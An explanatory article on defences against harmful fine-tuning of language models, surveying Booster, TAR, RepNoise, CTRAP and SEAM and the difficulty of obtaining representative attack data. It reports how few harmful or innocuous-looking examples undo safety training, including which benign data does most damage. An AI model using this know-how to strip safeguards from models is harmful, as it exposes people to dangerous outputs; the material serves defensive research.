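# Defences against harmful fine-tuning that train on simulated attacks, and the problem of obtaining attack data

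## What is harmful fine-tuning, and what must a defence achieve?

Harmful fine-tuning is further training of a safety-trained language model that makes it comply with harmful requests, whether or not the person training it intends this. It takes little data and little money, and the model stays as good as before at ordinary work. Since 2023 researchers have proposed several dozen defences. Some of these simulate the attack during training. The defender collects harmful examples, fine-tunes the model on them as an attacker would, and trains the model to resist. This works best if the defender's examples resemble the ones a real attacker will use, but the defender usually cannot know what those are.

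### Fine-tuning, safety training and refusal

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. This stage, pre-training, gives the model knowledge and fluency, but a model that merely continues text is not yet a useful or a careful assistant. Fine-tuning comes afterwards. A developer or a customer takes the finished model, supplies a much smaller set of prompts with the answers they want, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until those answers become more probable. For prompts uᵢ and answers aᵢ, and a model with parameters θ, fine-tuning looks for the change Δθ that minimises

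Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ).

This expression has the same form whatever the answers contain, so the procedure that trains a model to sort customer complaints will just as easily train it to answer requests for malware.

Safety training often uses fine-tuning too. The developer pairs harmful prompts with safe answers to make a safe set (papers call it the alignment dataset), then fine-tunes on this set until the model refuses such prompts. Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model using people's judgements of competing answers. Researchers call this the alignment stage, and it happens before any customer fine-tunes the model.

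Developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training, but undoing it can take far fewer. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models that were current at the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, each on 10 harmful prompts with harmful answers. They then gave the models 330 other harmful prompts and had GPT-4 grade the replies. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama, which reached 80.0% with 100 examples. Fine-tuning on 10 examples cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five parameter updates for Llama.

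Qi and colleagues suspect that so few examples are enough because safety training changes a model only near the surface. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), reports measurements that fit this explanation. They tracked the model's loss, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to a given answer. As the share of harmful data grew, the loss on a set of safe answers rose, so the model was losing its refusals. Fine-tuning on harmful answers also lowered the loss on harmful answers that were not in the training data. Plausibly, the model had learned the harmful material in pre-training and safety training had suppressed it, so a handful of examples could bring all of it back.

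Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even without an attacker. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo once through Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, the share of replies graded most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. An attacker can also look for harmless-looking data that does more damage. The effect depends heavily on the data, and Huang and colleagues saw hardly any rise in harmful replies after fine-tuning a model to label film reviews.

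### Who controls the training

In a fine-tuning service, users upload data and the provider trains and hosts the model. The user controls only the dataset. The provider can read and filter the data, choose the training algorithm and its settings, and test the model before deploying it. It also has a strong reason to prevent harmful answers, since they would all come from its own servers. Huang and colleagues consider a user who poisons a model to get the provider into legal trouble, although they think careless users are more common.

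The developer of an open-weight model has published its parameters, so anyone can retrain it on their own machines. The developer cannot see the training data, set the learning rate or recall the model. An attacker can also change the training objective or the model's architecture. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) puts only one limit on such an attacker, a budget too small to train a comparable model from scratch. An attacker who stole a closed model's parameters would be in the same position.

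People already retrain open-weight models in this way. In February 2024, Rosati and colleagues searched Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models, and got 267 results for "uncensored", 43 for "toxic" and 21 for "evil". Some of the models they examined were built from safety-trained models, and others from models that had no safety training. They found none built expressly for fraud or other crime, and many were for fiction or role-play, so the counts are better evidence of demand for models without refusals than of harm done.

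Fine-tuning services are becoming less available. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had not used it before, and its *Deprecations* page lists January 6, 2027 as the date from which existing customers can no longer start new jobs. Models they have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model. Tessl, a software vendor, reports that businesses can still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud platforms.

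### Where a defence can act

A defender can intervene at three points. One is the alignment stage, where the developer changes the safety training so that later fine-tuning does less damage. The developer does this once, and every copy of the model has the protection. Most defences that train against simulated attacks are applied at this stage.

A provider can also act while the user's job is running. It can mix examples from the safe set into the user's data, keep the parameters close to their starting values, or remove examples that look harmful. It can also repair the model after the job has finished, for instance by zeroing the parameters that contribute most to harmful answers. Both approaches require control over the training or the finished model, so neither works once the parameters are public. They also add computation to each job. Repeating the whole safety training after every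 upload would take too much computation, as Huang and colleagues point out, and might make the model worse at the user's task.

Defenders of open-weight models can therefore act only at the alignment stage, apart from filtering harmful text out of the pre-training data. They also know least at this stage, because the attack set, the data that the attacker or careless user will fine-tune on, does not exist yet.

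### What counts as a successful defence

Rosati and colleagues call a model immunized against harmful fine-tuning if it meets four conditions. These conditions are meant to exclude defences that prevent harm by making the model useless, such as one that makes it answer every prompt with gibberish.

Resistance is the obvious requirement. The defender picks a measure of harmfulness and a threshold φ, the most harm it will accept. Under strong resistance, the model stays at or below φ however many training steps the attacker takes. Under weak resistance, the model eventually exceeds φ, and the defender tries to make this take more steps than the attacker can pay for. For example, a weakly resistant model might learn to write phishing emails only after a training run that costs more than the fraud would bring in. Rosati and colleagues suggest setting φ to the harmfulness of the safety-trained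 model before any attack. They also mention a laxer standard, which requires only that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack, but they regard it as a research goal and would not call it a defence.

Stability requires the defended model to perform harmless tasks, such as summarising a news article, about as well as it did without the defence. It should also be no easier to trick with a cleverly worded prompt.

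Most of the difficulty comes from the generalization condition. The defender cannot expect to have the attacker's examples, so a defence built on one set of harmful data has to resist training on another. In the easier version, both sets come from the same domain, such as two different sets of toxic comments. In the harder, cross-domain version, the defender has toxic comments and the attacker uses questions and answers about committing crimes. An intermediate test leaves one kind of harm, such as animal abuse, out of the defender's data and uses it for the attack. A defender can check the other conditions with data it already has, but for generalization it can only choose stand-ins for the attack data and hope they are similar enough.

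The last condition, trainability, is that harmless fine-tuning should still work, and in roughly the same number of steps as without the defence. For example, a sports publisher should be able to teach the defended model to turn tables of results into match reports. Rosati and colleagues treat this condition as optional, since a model that nobody can retrain is still protected. However, they expect that people with innocent purposes would try to remove a defence that prevented retraining.

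Later papers sometimes use these terms differently. Huang and colleagues use "stability" to mean good performance on the user's own task after fine-tuning, which is closer to what Rosati and colleagues call "trainability".

### How researchers measure it

Most of the experiments rely on the BeaverTails dataset (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Its larger release has 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs. The questions come from 16,851 prompts, many written to provoke unsafe replies, and the labels cover 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to financial crime. Annotators marked 44.64% of the entries safe and 55.36% unsafe, so researchers can use the safe answers in a safe set and the unsafe ones in an attack. Ji and colleagues also used the labels to train a classifier to detect whether an answer is harmful, given its question.

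The main measure, the harmful score, is the percentage of a model's answers to harmful prompts that this classifier flags as unsafe, so lower is better. When Huang and colleagues checked the classifier, it missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. The human annotators who supplied the labels agreed with one another on safety only 81.68% of the time. A gap of a point or two between two defences therefore means little. Harmful scores are also not comparable with the figures of Qi and colleagues, who counted only replies that GPT-4 gave the worst of five grades.

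Fine-tuning accuracy is the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the user's legitimate task. The harmful fraction, p, is the share of examples in the fine-tuning dataset that are harmful. For example, if a user uploads 1,000 examples and p = 0.1, then 100 are harmful and 900 are ordinary.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, report results for Llama2-7B with ordinary safety training and no further defence. The user's task is SST2, which involves classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples and measured its harmful score on 1,000 test prompts.

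| Harmful fraction p | Harmful score | Fine-tuning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 81.5 |
| 0.05 | 21.9 | 91.7 |
| 0.1 | 33.7 | 93.1 |
| 0.15 | 49.3 | 92.7 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 92.9 |

Fifty harmful examples in a thousand are enough to make the model answer more than a fifth of harmful prompts unsafely. Accuracy on the film reviews is lowest for the clean dataset, so a customer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the contaminated runs had gone better. Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training had made the model less flexible and that the harmful examples reversed this. To meet the stricter threshold of Rosati and colleagues, a defence would have to keep the harmful score close to the 1.3 in the first row.

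These numbers vary with the task and the model. With p still at 0.1, the undefended Llama2-7B scores 14.8 when the user's task is school mathematics and 40.7 when it is general instruction-following. On the film reviews, Google's Gemma2-9B scores 64.3 and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B scores 25.5. A defence's harmful score is therefore hard to interpret without the undefended score for the same task and model. All of these models are small by present standards, and Huang and colleagues cite work in which the same attack did more damage to larger models.

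A more serious limitation is that the safe set, the harmful examples in the attack and the test prompts in this set-up all come from BeaverTails. The individual examples differ, but a defender who also takes practice material from BeaverTails is preparing for an attack from the same source. A low score is then evidence, at most, that the defence generalizes within that domain. Real attackers can get their data elsewhere, and the developer of an open-weight model must fix the parameters before attackers choose their data, so the developer has to prepare the model for data that the developer has not seen.

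## How does a defence train against a simulated attack?

Most simulation-based defences solve two problems, one inside the other. In the inner problem, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on the simulated attack set, the harmful examples the defender has collected. In the outer problem, the defender adjusts the parameters the attacker starts from, so that the same fine-tuning is less effective and the model stays useful. The defender repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, throws away the attacked copies and releases only the final starting parameters.

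### The inner and the outer problem

Write θ for the model's parameters and h(θ) for its harmful loss, the average loss on the simulated attack set. An attacker tries to reduce this loss. One step of fine-tuning does this by moving the parameters a short way in the direction in which h falls fastest:

θ′ = θ − α∇h(θ)

Here ∇h(θ) is the gradient, which records how quickly h rises as each parameter increases, and α is the size of the step. A simulated attack A(θ) is one such step or several in a row. The defender then looks for the θ that minimises

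λ₁ · R(A(θ)) + λ₂ · K(θ)

The first term, R, is a loss on the attacked copy that is high if the attack has worked. The second, K, is a loss on the model before any attack that is high if the model has lost something it should keep, such as its refusals or its general knowledge. Without K, the defender could make R low by replacing the model's parameters with random numbers. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the trade-off between the two terms.

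Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach for language models in *Self-Destructing Models*, adapting it from meta-learning. Meta-learning methods search for starting parameters from which a model can learn a new task in very few steps. Henderson and colleagues instead searched for starting parameters that make a harmful task hard to learn. Their small experiment used a BERT-style model, which classifies text rather than writing it. The resulting model was hard to retrain to identify a person's gender from a biography, but it could still learn to identify the person's profession.

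The outer problem is expensive to solve exactly. When the defender moves θ, the attacker's gradient changes as well, so the attack takes a different path. For a single attack step, the exact gradient of R(θ′) with respect to the starting parameters is

(I − α∇²h(θ)) ∇R(θ′)

where I is the identity matrix and ∇²h(θ) is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the attacker's gradient responds to each change in θ. Working with second derivatives for billions of parameters takes a great deal of computation, so defenders usually drop the matrix and keep ∇R(θ′). In practice they run the attack, work out which small change would reduce R at the point the attacker has reached, and make that change to the original parameters. This treats the attack as a fixed displacement that would be the same from any starting point, which is only approximately true.

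### Booster: weakening a single step

The simplest of these methods for language models simulates one step. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, started from the observation that each update on harmful data lowers the harmful loss sharply, while updates on film reviews raise it slightly. They therefore trained the model so that a harmful update would lower the loss by less. Booster minimises

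f(θ) + λ [ h(θ) − h(θ − α∇h(θ)/‖∇h(θ)‖) ]

The first term, f(θ), is the average loss on the safe set, and minimising it is ordinary safety training. The bracketed term is how much the harmful loss falls after one simulated attack step. Dividing the gradient by its length, ‖∇h(θ)‖, gives every simulated step the same length α, however steep the loss is. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. The defaults were λ = 5 and α = 0.1.

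Each training step requires three gradients. The defender first computes ∇f(θ) on a batch of safe examples, then ∇h(θ) on a batch of harmful ones. It takes the simulated step to θ′ and computes the harmful gradient again there, on the same harmful batch. With η as the learning rate, the update to the original parameters is

θ ← θ − η [ ∇f(θ) + λ(∇h(θ) − ∇h(θ′)) ]

The two harmful gradients have opposite signs in the update, so it lowers harmful loss at the attacker's starting point and raises it one step further on. This makes the slope between the two points shallower.

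Huang and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised the loss on the simulated attack set from 1.58 to 3.92, while Booster raised it only to 1.74. Harmful answers are therefore more probable in a Booster model at the start of an attack than in an ordinary safety-trained model. During fine-tuning, however, the Booster model's harmful loss fell slowly, and after 2,000 steps the ordinary model had the lower loss. The researchers also tried the more obvious approach of maximising harmful loss after the simulated step, but the loss grew without limit and the model repeated a single word in reply to every prompt.

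In the main experiment, on the film-review task with p = 0.1, Booster lowered the harmful score of Llama2-7B from 33.7 to 8.3 and left fine-tuning accuracy at 93%. It lowered the score of Qwen2-7B from 25.5 to 1.6. The benefit was much smaller when the user's task was general instruction-following (36.7 with Booster, 40.7 without).

The defence was less effective against larger attacks. When 200 of 1,000 examples were harmful, the defended model's harmful score was 25.5, compared with 61.7 for the undefended model. When 250 of 2,500 were harmful, the scores were 50.9 and 75.3. Under the immunization conditions, this is weak resistance, because an attacker can still succeed with more training.

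Safety training took 1.86 hours with Booster and 0.54 hours with the ordinary method. Choosing the settings may be a bigger problem. Lengthening the simulated step from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the harmful score to 72.4, and setting λ to 100 raised it to 77.2, so a badly tuned Booster was worse than no defence. Huang and colleagues suggest that a step that is too long no longer resembles real fine-tuning. They also found that the best settings vary with the user's task, which the developer does not know when choosing them.

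### TAR: longer attacks by several attackers

An attacker who has downloaded a model can train it for hundreds of steps, so a single simulated step is a poor imitation of a real attack. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) simulated 64-step attacks with different data and settings. They called the method Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR).

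Their main experiments concerned knowledge more than refusals. They wanted Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to do badly on expert questions in biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, and to keep doing badly after someone fine-tuned it on texts about those subjects. The questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to weapons but not directly hazardous. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average.

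TAR has two phases. The first installs an ordinary safeguard that need not survive fine-tuning. A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector of numbers, which its layers then transform in turn. Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to turn the vectors for hazardous text towards fixed random directions. This alone lowered accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to 61.6% on average.

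The second phase makes the safeguard last. It minimises

λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

This has the same form as the general problem above. E is an average over the simulated attackers, and attack(θ) is the model that one of them produces. L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which the defender computes on D_TR, a fifth of the hazardous text that the simulated attackers never train on. L_retain protects general ability, and the defender computes it on harmless text, D_retain:

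L_retain = E[ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖z_θ(x) − z₀(x)‖² ]

Here x is a piece of harmless text and L_LM is the usual loss for predicting its next token. The model's internal vectors for x are z_θ(x), and they were z₀(x) at the end of the first phase. The squared distance between z_θ(x) and z₀(x) penalises the defender for changing how the model processes harmless text.

For biosecurity, TAR used six simulated attackers, combining three training plans with two learning rates. Two of the plans used different collections of biology text. In the third, the attacker trained on harmless text first and switched to biology at a random point. The researchers added this third plan after similar real attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR, and it reduced the model's average accuracy after attack from 44.9% to 35.2%.

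For each update, Tamirisa and colleagues ran one 64-step attack, because running a separate attack of every length would have taken too long. They treated the parameters at points along the way, for example at every fourth step, as the results of shorter attacks. They computed the tamper-resistance loss at each of these points, added up the gradients and applied the sum to the original parameters. They did this 750 times on eight high-end GPUs.

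The choice of L_TR turned out to matter a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had used the attacker's own loss with its sign reversed, so that the defender tried to make it as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to produce an enormous loss in the first few attack steps, after which the attacker recovered and finished with a low one. They got better results with entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

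H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. H is largest, at about 11.76, when the model assigns equal probability to all 128,256 tokens. Setting L_TR = −H trains the model to do this on hazardous text even after an attack. By the end of training, entropy stayed high through all 64 simulated steps. In one longer test, it stayed near its maximum for about 200 steps.

The researchers then attacked the finished models in up to 26 ways, running each attack for 500 steps by default. The table gives average accuracy after these attacks for TAR and for LLMU, the best of the four other methods they tested. The last two columns give accuracy on unrelated school, university and professional subjects before any attack.

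| Subject | WMDP, undefended (%) | WMDP, LLMU after attacks (%) | WMDP, TAR after attacks (%) | Other subjects, undefended (%) | Other subjects, TAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

In 2024 this was far more resistance than any earlier method had shown in these tests, but accuracy on other subjects fell by 10.6 points on average, which is hard to reconcile with the stability condition. The defender can choose a milder version by reducing λ_TR. In the biosecurity experiment, reducing it from 4 to 1 left accuracy on other subjects at 62.5%, but biosecurity accuracy after attacks rose to 39.9%. Harmless fine-tuning still worked on the protected model. Two passes through economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%,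 and its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

These figures come from a revised version of the paper. After the first release, Tamirisa and colleagues found that their harmless dataset contained a lot of hazardous material, and that a software bug had made the attacks show examples in some of the same orders as training. After they fixed both problems, the protection held fairly consistently for 500 steps, but by 1,000 steps it varied from run to run.

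TAR was much less successful at preserving refusals. For this version, the simulated attackers trained on harmful answers, and L_TR was the loss from direct preference optimisation, a training method that uses pairs of answers. This loss is low if the attacked model still favours a refusal over the harmful answer, relative to a reference model. After real fine-tuning attacks, prompts designed to get round refusals succeeded 72.5% of the time on the undefended model and 63.9% on the TAR model (the paper's text gives 61.7%). Before the attacks, these prompts succeeded more often on the TAR model (31.4%) than on the undefended one (14.7%). TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

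### RepNoise: scrambling the model's representations of harmful text

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) introduced RepNoise, which trains on a simulated attack set but has no inner problem, because the defender never takes an attack step. Instead, RepNoise tries to remove from the model whatever an attacker would otherwise recover.

The vectors inside a language model are its representations of the text. Suppose that the vectors for a harmful passage looked like random noise. Later layers could then learn nothing about the passage from them, and an attacker would have to rebuild useful vectors before the model could produce harmful answers again. Rosati and colleagues express this through mutual information, I(X; Z), which measures how much one can learn about the text X from its representation Z. The output Y depends on the text only through the representation,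 so

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

If the representation contains no information about the text, neither can the output. The researchers also give a mathematical argument that lowering I(X; Z) makes fine-tuning less likely to produce a harmful model in a given number of steps. The argument leaves out some terms of the theory it builds on, including the randomness of training, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

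RepNoise minimises

ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent

The stability loss, ℓ_stability, is the ordinary loss on safe answers, and it keeps the model working. The noise loss, ℓ_noise, measures how far the vectors for harmful answers are from random noise. The last term, ℓ_ascent, is the loss on harmful answers, which training increases because the term is subtracted. The weights α and β are unrelated to the step size α in Booster.

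Each training step uses a batch of questions, each with a harmful and a safe answer. The defender masks the tokens that the two versions share, mainly the question itself, so that the model does not lose the ability to read questions. The defender then computes the noise loss in every layer, using maximum mean discrepancy to compare the vectors for the harmful answer with samples from a normal distribution. This statistic is close to zero when two sets of samples seem to come from the same distribution. The defender also uses the model's output layer to get a prediction from each layer, and increases the harmful loss of all these predictions. Because this loss can become very large, the defender takes its logarithm before adding it to the total.

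Changing every layer seems essential to the defence. Without the noise term, training changed mostly the last layers, and the protection disappeared under stronger attacks. In another test, Rosati and colleagues held the first ten layers fixed during the defence. After a moderate attack, the model's answers had an average harmfulness of 0.73, as rated by a classifier on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.08 when the defence had trained all the layers.

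The main experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat, which scored 0.05 before any attack. Fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples raised this to between 0.72 and 0.74, depending on the learning rate. With RepNoise, the score after the attack was 0.12 or 0.13. The defence hardly changed the model's general ability (0.45 on a broad test of knowledge, against 0.46 before), and the defended model learned five harmless writing tasks about as well as the undefended one.

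These results describe a best case, because the defence had trained on the same examples that the attacker used. In a fairer test, the researchers trained RepNoise on 5,000 BeaverTails examples and attacked with 5,000 others, and harmfulness stayed at or below 0.12. So the method did not need the attacker's exact examples, though both sets came from the same source.

RepNoise did less well in the main Booster experiment. Huang and colleagues measured a harmful score of 32.1, barely better than the undefended model's 33.7, although the attack data again came from BeaverTails. Unlike in the earlier tests, they carried out the safety training themselves, trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and mixed the harmful examples with film reviews. It is unclear which of these differences explains the gap. Rosati and colleagues report that RepNoise is sensitive to its settings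 and that a determined search for stronger attacks can defeat it.

### CTRAP and SEAM: making the model break

The methods so far try to stop the attacker from making the model harmful. A defence can instead let the attack proceed and make the resulting model useless. *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that removing harmful knowledge cannot protect a capable model for long, because the model can use its general abilities to relearn it. In the paper's experiments on Llama2-7B, RepNoise and another method of this type slowed an attack at first, but after about 400 steps the harmful loss was close to that of an undefended model.

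CTRAP, short for "collapse trap", keeps the single simulated step of Booster and changes what the defender wants to find at the end of it. The target is a model that produces the same token e, such as the word "error", whatever the input. The collapse loss measures how far a model is from this state:

ℓ_collapse(θ) = E[ −(1/|y|) Σₜ log p(e | x, y₍<t₎; θ) ]

Here x is an ordinary prompt, y is its answer with |y| tokens, and y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before position t. The loss is low when the model gives e a high probability at every position. The defender then minimises

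ℓ(θ; D_alignment) + λ · ℓ_collapse(θ − α∇h(θ))

The first term is the loss on a mixture of safe and ordinarily helpful answers, which keeps the released model behaving normally. The second is the collapse loss, calculated after the parameters take one harmful step. Training therefore aims for parameters at which the model works, but from which a step towards harmful answers also moves it towards "error". Fine-tuning on harmless data should move the parameters in other directions and so not trigger the collapse.

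Yi and colleagues tested this on datasets of 100 to 500 examples, all harmful. For Gemma2-9B, the average harmful score was 5.2 with CTRAP and 39.4 without a defence. Booster did no better than the undefended model with 300 or more examples. CTRAP protected Llama2-7B less well, with an average of 10.4 against 34.2 without a defence. After fine-tuning on clean data for film reviews, news classification and school mathematics, accuracy with CTRAP was within a point of accuracy without a defence, averaged over three models.

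*Self-Destructive Language Model* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes SEAM, which also damages a model that someone fine-tunes on harmful data, but does so by controlling the directions of the gradients. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary data. An attack step of −αg_h changes the ordinary loss by roughly −α(g_h · g_b). SEAM trains the model so that the two gradients point in opposing directions. This makes g_h · g_b negative, so each step that teaches the model to comply with harmful requests raises the ordinary loss and makes the model worse at other tasks. SEAM also raises the harmful loss before release, so that an attack needs more training and does more damage. Wang and colleagues report that the defended model resisted weak attacks and lost its general abilities under strong ones.

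Breaking the model is useful against an attacker but may harm a careless user, because a few harmful examples in an otherwise ordinary dataset could ruin the fine-tuned model. Tamirisa and colleagues found a similar side effect with TAR. When their safeguard withstood an attack, the attacked model had also become poor at other subjects, and they warn legitimate users to keep hazardous text out of their data. The accuracy figures for CTRAP come from clean datasets, so they do not show how a model would perform after fine-tuning on slightly contaminated data.

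### What data the defender needs

All these methods need harmful material, and all of them need something harmless to set against it. The table lists what the researchers used.

| Defence | Simulated attack set | Safe or harmless data |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | 5,000 harmful prompts with harmful answers, derived from BeaverTails | 5,000 harmful prompts with safe answers, from the same source |
| TAR, biosecurity | 7,558 passages on cell biology from the Pile, a public text collection, and 54,258 from a public set of biology dialogues | 42,426 other passages from the Pile, and general instructions with answers |
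| TAR, chemical security | A private collection of texts | As for biosecurity |
| TAR, cybersecurity | Just over 18,000 public write-ups from security competitions | As for biosecurity |
| TAR, refusals | The rejected answers in a public preference dataset from Anthropic | Refusals for the same dataset, and general instructions with answers |
| RepNoise | 10,000 BeaverTails questions with harmful answers | Safe answers to the same 10,000 questions |
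| CTRAP | 5,000 harmful prompts with harmful answers, derived from BeaverTails | 5,000 harmful prompts with safe answers, and 5,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat |

The methods need different kinds of data. Booster and CTRAP can draw harmful and safe examples separately. RepNoise needs both a harmful and a safe answer to each question, which Rosati and colleagues acknowledge makes the data more expensive to collect. When the aim is to suppress knowledge, TAR can use plain text about a subject, but the defender has to decide which parts of the subject are hazardous. For biosecurity, the TAR researchers had another language model sort passages from the Pile into cell biology and everything else, which is a rough boundary. A developer with no harmful answers would need a method such as Vaccine, which trains only on safe examples.

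The number of examples may not be the main obstacle. When Huang and colleagues repeated their experiment with smaller simulated attack sets, the harmful score was 54 or more with 20 or fewer harmful examples, but fell to 5.1 with 50. With 5,000 examples it was only slightly lower, at 4.0. If so few are enough, almost any developer could write them by hand. However, the examples in the actual attack came from the same dataset as the simulated ones, BeaverTails, so the result may not hold for an attack set from another source.

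### How the protection can miss the real attack

A model with two parameters is enough to show why the source matters. Suppose that the loss on the simulated attack set depends only on the first parameter, x:

L(x) = x² / (1 + x²)

The loss is 0 at x = 0, where the model readily gives harmful answers, and it approaches 1 as x grows. Suppose each attack step lowers x by 0.5. If x starts at 1, one step takes the loss from 0.50 to 0.20, a fall of 0.30.

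Booster's penalty, with a step length of 0.5, is this fall in the loss. The slope of the loss is 0.50 at x = 1 and 0.64 at x = 0.5, where the simulated step ends. Booster's update subtracts a multiple of 0.50 − 0.64, which is negative, so x increases. If x had started at 0.5, the same rule would have pushed it down towards compliance, which is why Booster also needs its safety term. If the defender repeats the update until x = 3, an attack step lowers the loss from 0.900 to 0.862, a fall of 0.038, which is about an eighth of the original fall. The attacker can still succeed, but now needs five steps instead of one to bring x down to 0.5 and the loss to 0.20.

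Now suppose that the real attacker has different data, and that the loss on this data has the same form in the second parameter, y:

L(y) = y² / (1 + y²)

y also starts at 1. Changing y has no effect on the simulated loss, so the simulated attacker never changes it, and the penalty gives the defender no reason to change it either. When training ends, x is 3 and y is still 1. The real attacker's first step lowers y to 0.5 and the loss falls by 0.30, just as it would have without the defence. A defender who tested the model only on their own data would have measured a fall of 0.038 and concluded that the model was well protected.

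The example shows how such a gap can arise, but not how large it is in real models. It assumes that the two losses share no parameters. In a language model, different kinds of harmful text pass through the same layers and depend on many of the same parameters, so training against one kind may give some protection against another. Experiments are needed to measure how much protection it gives.

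## Why is representative attack data hard to obtain?

Representative attack data is hard to obtain for two reasons. First, defenders have to choose the data before anyone uploads a dataset or downloads the model, and it is hard to predict what attackers will use because many different kinds of data can undo safety training. Second, some data is illegal, dangerous or expensive to gather, even for a defender who knows exactly what an attacker would use.

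Predicting what data attackers will use and collecting that data are separate problems with different solutions, though researchers often treat them as one. A defender who cannot predict the data needs training examples that also protect against attacks they do not resemble, while one who cannot collect it needs legal permission, money or a safe substitute. For example, a public dataset of everyday instructions is free to download, but few people would have thought of it as an attack set. Anyone can predict that some people will want a model to produce images of child sexual abuse, but a developer cannot simply gather such images to train against.

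### Harmful questions with harmful answers

Most simulated attack sets pair harmful questions with compliant answers. They represent one real kind of attack well. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 such pairs, 91.8% of its replies received the worst grade for harmfulness, only slightly more than after fine-tuning on ten.

A defender who relies on such a set assumes that the attacker's examples contain answers, that the answers are visibly harmful, and that they concern the same kinds of harm the defender wants to prevent. The last assumption can fail even in this simple kind of attack. In *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, Gong, Ran and colleagues compared attacks on three models whose developers had used different safety training methods. Datasets that covered many harmful topics did the most damage, but fine-tuning on a single topic also made the models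 more willing to answer questions on others. A defender worried about fraud therefore cannot limit the simulated attack set to fraud.

### Ordinary data that weakens refusals

Training on data that contains nothing harmful can still make a model less safe. Qi and colleagues found that one pass through Dolly, a public set of everyday instructions with answers, raised the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies that received the worst grade from 4.5% to 23.9%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share rose from 0% to 18.8% after training on questions and answers about pictures. A simulated attacker who trains only on harmful answers may never move the parameters in the same direction as these datasets.

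In both models and with every harmless dataset, safety fell more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other subjects. Qi and colleagues suggest that safety training had covered these subjects less thoroughly, or that the pre-training text was responsible. If the first explanation is right, a developer could strengthen safety training on these subjects without predicting which datasets people will use for fine-tuning.

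Averages over a whole dataset hide large differences between examples. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used keywords to remove visibly harmful entries from Alpaca and Dolly. They then ranked the remaining examples by how likely they were to weaken refusals, once using the model's internal vectors and once using its gradients. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 100 examples and gave it 520 harmful instructions. The table shows the percentage of replies that received the worst of five grades from GPT-3.5, averaged over five runs. Before fine-tuning, the figure was 0%.

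| Training data | From Alpaca (%) | From Dolly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| Top 100, ranked by internal vectors | 71.0 | 31.8 |
| Top 100, ranked by gradients | 66.5 | 53.3 |
| The whole dataset | 34.6 | 44.8 |

Training on 100 explicitly harmful examples gave 65.8%, slightly less than the most damaging selection from Alpaca. Many of the examples in that selection were lists or mathematics questions. Randomly chosen mathematics problems also did more damage than randomly chosen general instructions, so a customer who wanted a mathematics tutor might unknowingly upload a risky dataset.

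Similarity to known harmful data turned out to be an unreliable guide. In one test, He and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by this similarity alone. The 100 most similar examples gave 46.6%, but the 100 least similar gave 53.1%. A more refined ranking corrected the order, and its bottom 100 gave only 3.8%.

A defender can collect everyday instructions in minutes, so the only difficulty is predicting that an attacker will use them. However, if the defender added them to the simulated attack set, a defence such as Booster would train the model to learn slowly from the data most customers want it to learn from, making it more resistant to attack but less trainable.

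### Data that moderation does not detect

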